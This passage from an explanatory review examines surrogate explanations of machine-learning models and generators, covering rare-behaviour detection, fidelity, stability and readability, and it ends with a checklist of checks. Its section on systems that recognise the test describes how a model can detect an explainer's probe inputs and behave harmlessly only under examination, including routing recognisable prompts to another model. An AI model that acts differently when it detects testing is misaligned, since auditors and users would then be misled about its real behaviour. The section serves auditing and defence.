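Suppose that a language model gives dangerous advice for 1 prompt in 100,000. The probability that 10,000 randomly chosen prompts all miss this behaviour is

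(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

An analyst will therefore see no example of it about 90 percent of the time. A tree that omits the behaviour but is otherwise perfect agrees with the model on 99.999 percent of prompts. If the model answers 10 million prompts a day, the tree is still wrong on 100 of them.

About 300,000 random prompts give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. A single example is rarely enough to justify a new leaf, and collecting 20 would take about 2 million prompts on average. Growing the tree with TREPAN does not solve this, because TREPAN adds queries where it has already found disagreement.

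If n random tests produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 tests, this limit is 0.03 percent, which is 30 times the rate of the dangerous advice.

Testing is much more efficient if the analyst can guess where to look. Suppose all the dangerous answers are responses to prompts about medicines, which make up 1 percent of prompts. The behaviour then occurs in 1 of every 1,000 prompts about medicines, and the chance that 10,000 tests on that subject would all miss it is less than 1 in 20,000. Without such a guess, the analyst has to keep searching. Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that in general only probing can reveal where an explanation made from outside differs from the system, and by how much.

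### What high fidelity leaves open

A surrogate can reproduce most of a model's predictions and still lose what made the model accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network. The R² against the true costs was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on those costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate is still a fair summary of the network's predictions, but the ordinary linear model is better for understanding insurance costs.

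Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range. Within this range, the linear surrogate's error against the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the highest-income tenth of the data, the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's, because the network did badly there. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both cases, so the fidelity score did not reflect this change.

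Two models can also give similar answers for different reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether researchers can study an open language model to learn about a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of each answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. The table gives the median squared correlation between pairs of models, for the log-odds themselves (prediction) and for the changes (attribution):

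| Comparison | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Open with closed models, deleting sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| All pairs, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| All pairs, only questions whose answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| All pairs, only questions whose answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |

The models agreed more about the answers than about which parts of the text mattered. Random variation explains little of this gap, since repeated measurements gave an attribution agreement of at least 0.913. But much of the agreement in prediction came from models favouring the correct answer, and the gap nearly disappears once the correct answer is fixed (last two rows).

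An open model was more informative when one sentence strongly supported its answer. In the third of prompts with the strongest support, Qwen 2.5-14B had an 82 percent success rate at identifying the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o, compared with 63 percent for a simple count of shared words. Qwen's rate fell to 47 percent in the other prompts. The study could not include GPT-5 or Claude because users cannot access the necessary probabilities.

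Surrogates trained on another model's answers can have the same problem, although none of the models above was one. If "snowy" and "winter" always occur together in the test prompts, a tree that tests for "winter" will perfectly match a generator that responds only to "snowy" on those prompts. The analyst can find the mistake by deleting one word at a time and comparing the tree's response with the generator's.

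An essay-scoring study shows how much readability can cost. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, explained six neural networks that score school essays, using 61 measurable features such as sentence length and vocabulary. They compared four surrogates by R² against the networks' scores:

| Surrogate | R² across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Linear model on six groups of features chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 |
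| Linear model on groups of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Linear model on statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest on individual features | 0.81–0.95 |

The forests did not reproduce 5 to 19 percent of the variance. They were also the only surrogates tested on new essays, so their real advantage may be larger than it appears in the table. But a forest of 100 trees is too large to read, so the researchers explained it with SHAP scores. Those scores show which features help predict a network's marks, though the network may use other properties of the text that correlate with those features.

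A single global surrogate, even a faithful one, can also blur differences between parts of the input range. In the physiology study, researchers ranked the inputs for six outputs in each of eight groups of simulations. The Morris analysis produced 25 different sets of top three inputs, whereas SHAP scores from the single surrogate produced only nine.

### Stability

If two tests have almost the same true gain, a greedy algorithm picks one by chance, and a different first test can change the whole tree below it.

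Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, calculate how many queries it takes to prevent this. With n queries, the estimated difference Δ between the gains of two tests is approximately normal, with variance v/n. The chance that a fresh sample of the same size would reverse the choice is then about

p = Φ(−Δ / √(2v/n)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number is below a. To reduce this chance from p to α, the analyst needs about

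n′ = n·(z_α / z_p)²

queries, where z_p is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability p. If 1,000 queries leave a 30 percent chance of a reversal, reducing it to 10 percent takes about 6,000. Halving the difference between the gains quadruples the number of queries.

Zhou and colleagues built this calculation into a tree-growing algorithm that keeps querying until its choice of split is reliable or it reaches a query limit. They tested it on a random forest with five inputs, fitting 100 trees to the forest at each limit. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95 percent of new inputs whether the limit was 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million queries per split. But all 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was 1 million. An agreement rate of 95 percent is therefore weak evidence that another analyst would get the same tree.

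They also explained a forest that diagnoses depression from 88 questions. With up to 500,000 queries per split, 86 of 100 repetitions produced the same tree, which reaches a diagnosis after at most five questions and gives the same diagnosis as the forest about 90 percent of the time. That many queries would be impractical for many generators. Instruct-Pix2Pix needed 17 seconds per picture, so a single split could take 98 days.

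Lu and Lee (2022) prove in *Distillation Decision Tree* that, for common splitting criteria, the chosen split converges to the best one as the number of queries grows. The proof assumes a single best split, which the three-switch system y = 2·c1 + c2·c3 + z does not always have. Once the tree has tested c1, switches c2 and c3 have exactly the same gain, so more queries cannot settle which comes next. Both orders give the same predictions, so two trees can look different and still describe the same behaviour. One tree therefore does not show that the switch nearer the top matters more.

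Linear surrogates have similar problems. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census data. Redrawing the sample from the same pool changed which input was most important in 8 percent of cases, while the average error stayed at 0.0064. Shuffling the inputs to break their correlations did so in 16 to 20 percent of cases, again with almost no change in error.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, measured both properties for linear surrogates of random forests. They resampled the data 50 times for each fitted forest, refitted the surrogate and recorded the relative change D_b in its coefficients. Their stability score is the average of 1/(1 + D_b), so 1 means no change. Some of their results were:

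| Dataset | Fidelity (R²) | Stability | Average change in coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Energy efficiency | 0.93 | 0.89 | 12% |
| California house prices | 0.78 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.40 | 0.89 | 13% |

The surrogate for house prices was nearly twice as faithful as the one for bicycle rentals, but much less stable. Kim and colleagues prove that neither property guarantees the other. If y = u1 + u2 and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, a linear surrogate is perfectly faithful, but a small sampling error can become 100 times larger in its coefficients. If y depends mostly on u², a linear surrogate can give almost the same coefficient every time and still explain almost nothing.

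### Systems that recognise the test

A dishonest owner can build a system that behaves well whenever someone tries to explain it, because LIME and similar methods send artificial inputs that often differ visibly from real ones. In Burger's experiments, adding random noise to census records produced impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses, in 73 percent of cases. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not help.

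Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how an owner can exploit this. The owner trains a detector to distinguish real inputs from an explainer's artificial ones and combines two models:

answer(c) = biased model's answer, if the detector classifies c as real,

answer(c) = harmless model's answer, otherwise.

In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-Like Deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested a defence that replaces the explainer's usual samples with more realistic ones from a data generator. For the generator, they tried a VAE, an RBF network (a network of bell-shaped functions) and a collection of random trees. The title refers to Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

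Each biased model used only one sensitive input, such as race, and each harmless model used one or two irrelevant inputs. The table shows how often LIME correctly ranked the sensitive input first when the owner expected its usual samples:

| Data and number of irrelevant inputs | Usual samples | VAE | RBF network | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, one | 0% | 67.6% | 100% | 100% |
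| Criminal defendants, two | 10% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, one | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Crime rates, one | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Crime rates, two | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

The VAE worked well in only one of the five tests, which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute to poorly chosen settings. Every generator failed on the crime data. Many of the 100 inputs in that dataset are population shares that must add up to 1, and the researchers believe the generators did not reproduce these relations closely enough.

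An owner can also prepare for the defence by training the detector on the same kind of realistic samples. For the defendants with one irrelevant input, the VAE's success rate then fell to 49 percent, while the random trees still exposed the bias every time. Preparing for the random trees also weakened the deception, because the detector then classified only 54 percent of real defendants as real, and the biased model could act only on those.

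A fidelity test on fresh artificial inputs cannot reveal this kind of deception, because the harmless model answers those too. The analyst needs to compare the explanation with the system's answers to real users. The provider of a generator could deceive an analyst in the same way, because a prompt with missing words, such as "to make snowing", is easy to recognise and send to a different model.

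### Whether to use surrogates at all

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. A surrogate that matched the original everywhere could replace it, so one used only to explain the original must be wrong somewhere, and its user may not know where. Rudin also disputed the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, particularly when the inputs already have clear meanings.

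Lu and Lee, by contrast, argue that unreadable models often predict better because they capture more of the structure in the data, and that a tree fitted to such a model can show people this structure. The evidence is mixed. Craven and Shavlik's trees were more accurate when fitted to a network than to the data, but Eshbaugh's linear surrogate was less accurate than a linear model fitted to the data.

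Sheh and Monteath argue that how closely an explanation must match the system depends on its use. If a service robot surprises its owner, a plausible account that fits its usual behaviour may be enough. After an accident, investigators need the actual reason for the decision, and an explanation made from outside the system may bear little relation to that reason. Zhou and colleagues add that if a tree replaces the original model, the tree correctly explains its own predictions, even if chance partly determined its structure. This would apply to an operator who ran the power grid with the distilled tree.

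Rudin's alternative often won't work for generators, because no small readable model can produce photographs or essays. It is more practical when the generator is a copy of something simpler. For the pedestrian bridge, an engineer could fit a tree directly to the simulator's costs and avoid the errors that a CVAE adds. That tree would not explain the CVAE's designs, but it might answer the engineer's question about costs.

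### Whether people can use the tree

State and colleagues describe decision trees as intelligible unless they are large, but there is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves, and one of depth 10 has 1,024. A person can still follow a single path through the larger tree, but can hardly keep all its rules in mind.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as minimising

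disagreement with the system + λ × size of the surrogate,

where size can mean depth or the number of rules. With λ = 0.002 and size measured in leaves, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces disagreement by more than 0.2 percentage points. The formula does not supply λ, which should depend on what readers can manage.

The most direct test is whether people can predict the system's answers. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls this simulatability and measures it by asking participants to predict either the answer for a new input or how the answer will change when the input changes. The researchers measured accuracy before and after participants saw explanations, which isolates the effect of the explanations. The Prototype method helped people predict the effects of input changes for both text and tabular data.

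In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how a classifier's predictions and explanations changed. They later predicted the classifier's output only slightly better than by guessing, and the explanations did not help. This was true even for a linear model, which researchers usually consider readable.

Studies of trees suggest that an explanation's format and its audience both affect how well people can use it. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) describes a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, in which 51 non-experts classified cases using decision tables, trees or rules. Participants did best with the tables, judged by accuracy, response time and confidence. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict the actions of a computer-controlled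 agent. People with little experience of computer science predicted better from a modified text description than from a tree, while more experienced participants tended to prefer trees and programs.

These experiments show that a small, faithful tree may still not help its intended readers, though none of them tested a tree fitted to an image or text generator.

### Checks to ask for

Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of the artificial inputs and sensitivity to sampling separately, because a combined score would require a judgement about how much each one matters in the application at hand. *Context-Adaptive Inference* adds that a report should state the share of cases with an acceptable local fit and mark the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. A reader of a surrogate explanation can ask:

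1. Where did the test inputs come from, and do they resemble the cases that matter to the reader? They should be new, with no near-copies among the inputs used for fitting.
2. How well does a constant answer score on the same inputs, and what is the fidelity in the leaf that contains the reader's own case?
3. Did the analyst compare the tree with the original system or only with a copy, and did repeated runs separate the tree's errors from noise?
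4. How rare a behaviour could the test have found? If the answer is "1 in 3,000", the explanation offers no assurance about anything rarer.
5. If the explanation names an important input, does changing that input alone have the predicted effect on the system?
6. If the analyst fits ten trees to fresh samples, how many have the same first test, and how often do their predictions agree?
7. Does the explanation also match the system's recorded answers to real users, who did not know that anyone would examine them?
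8. Can the intended readers predict the system's answers better with the tree than without it?
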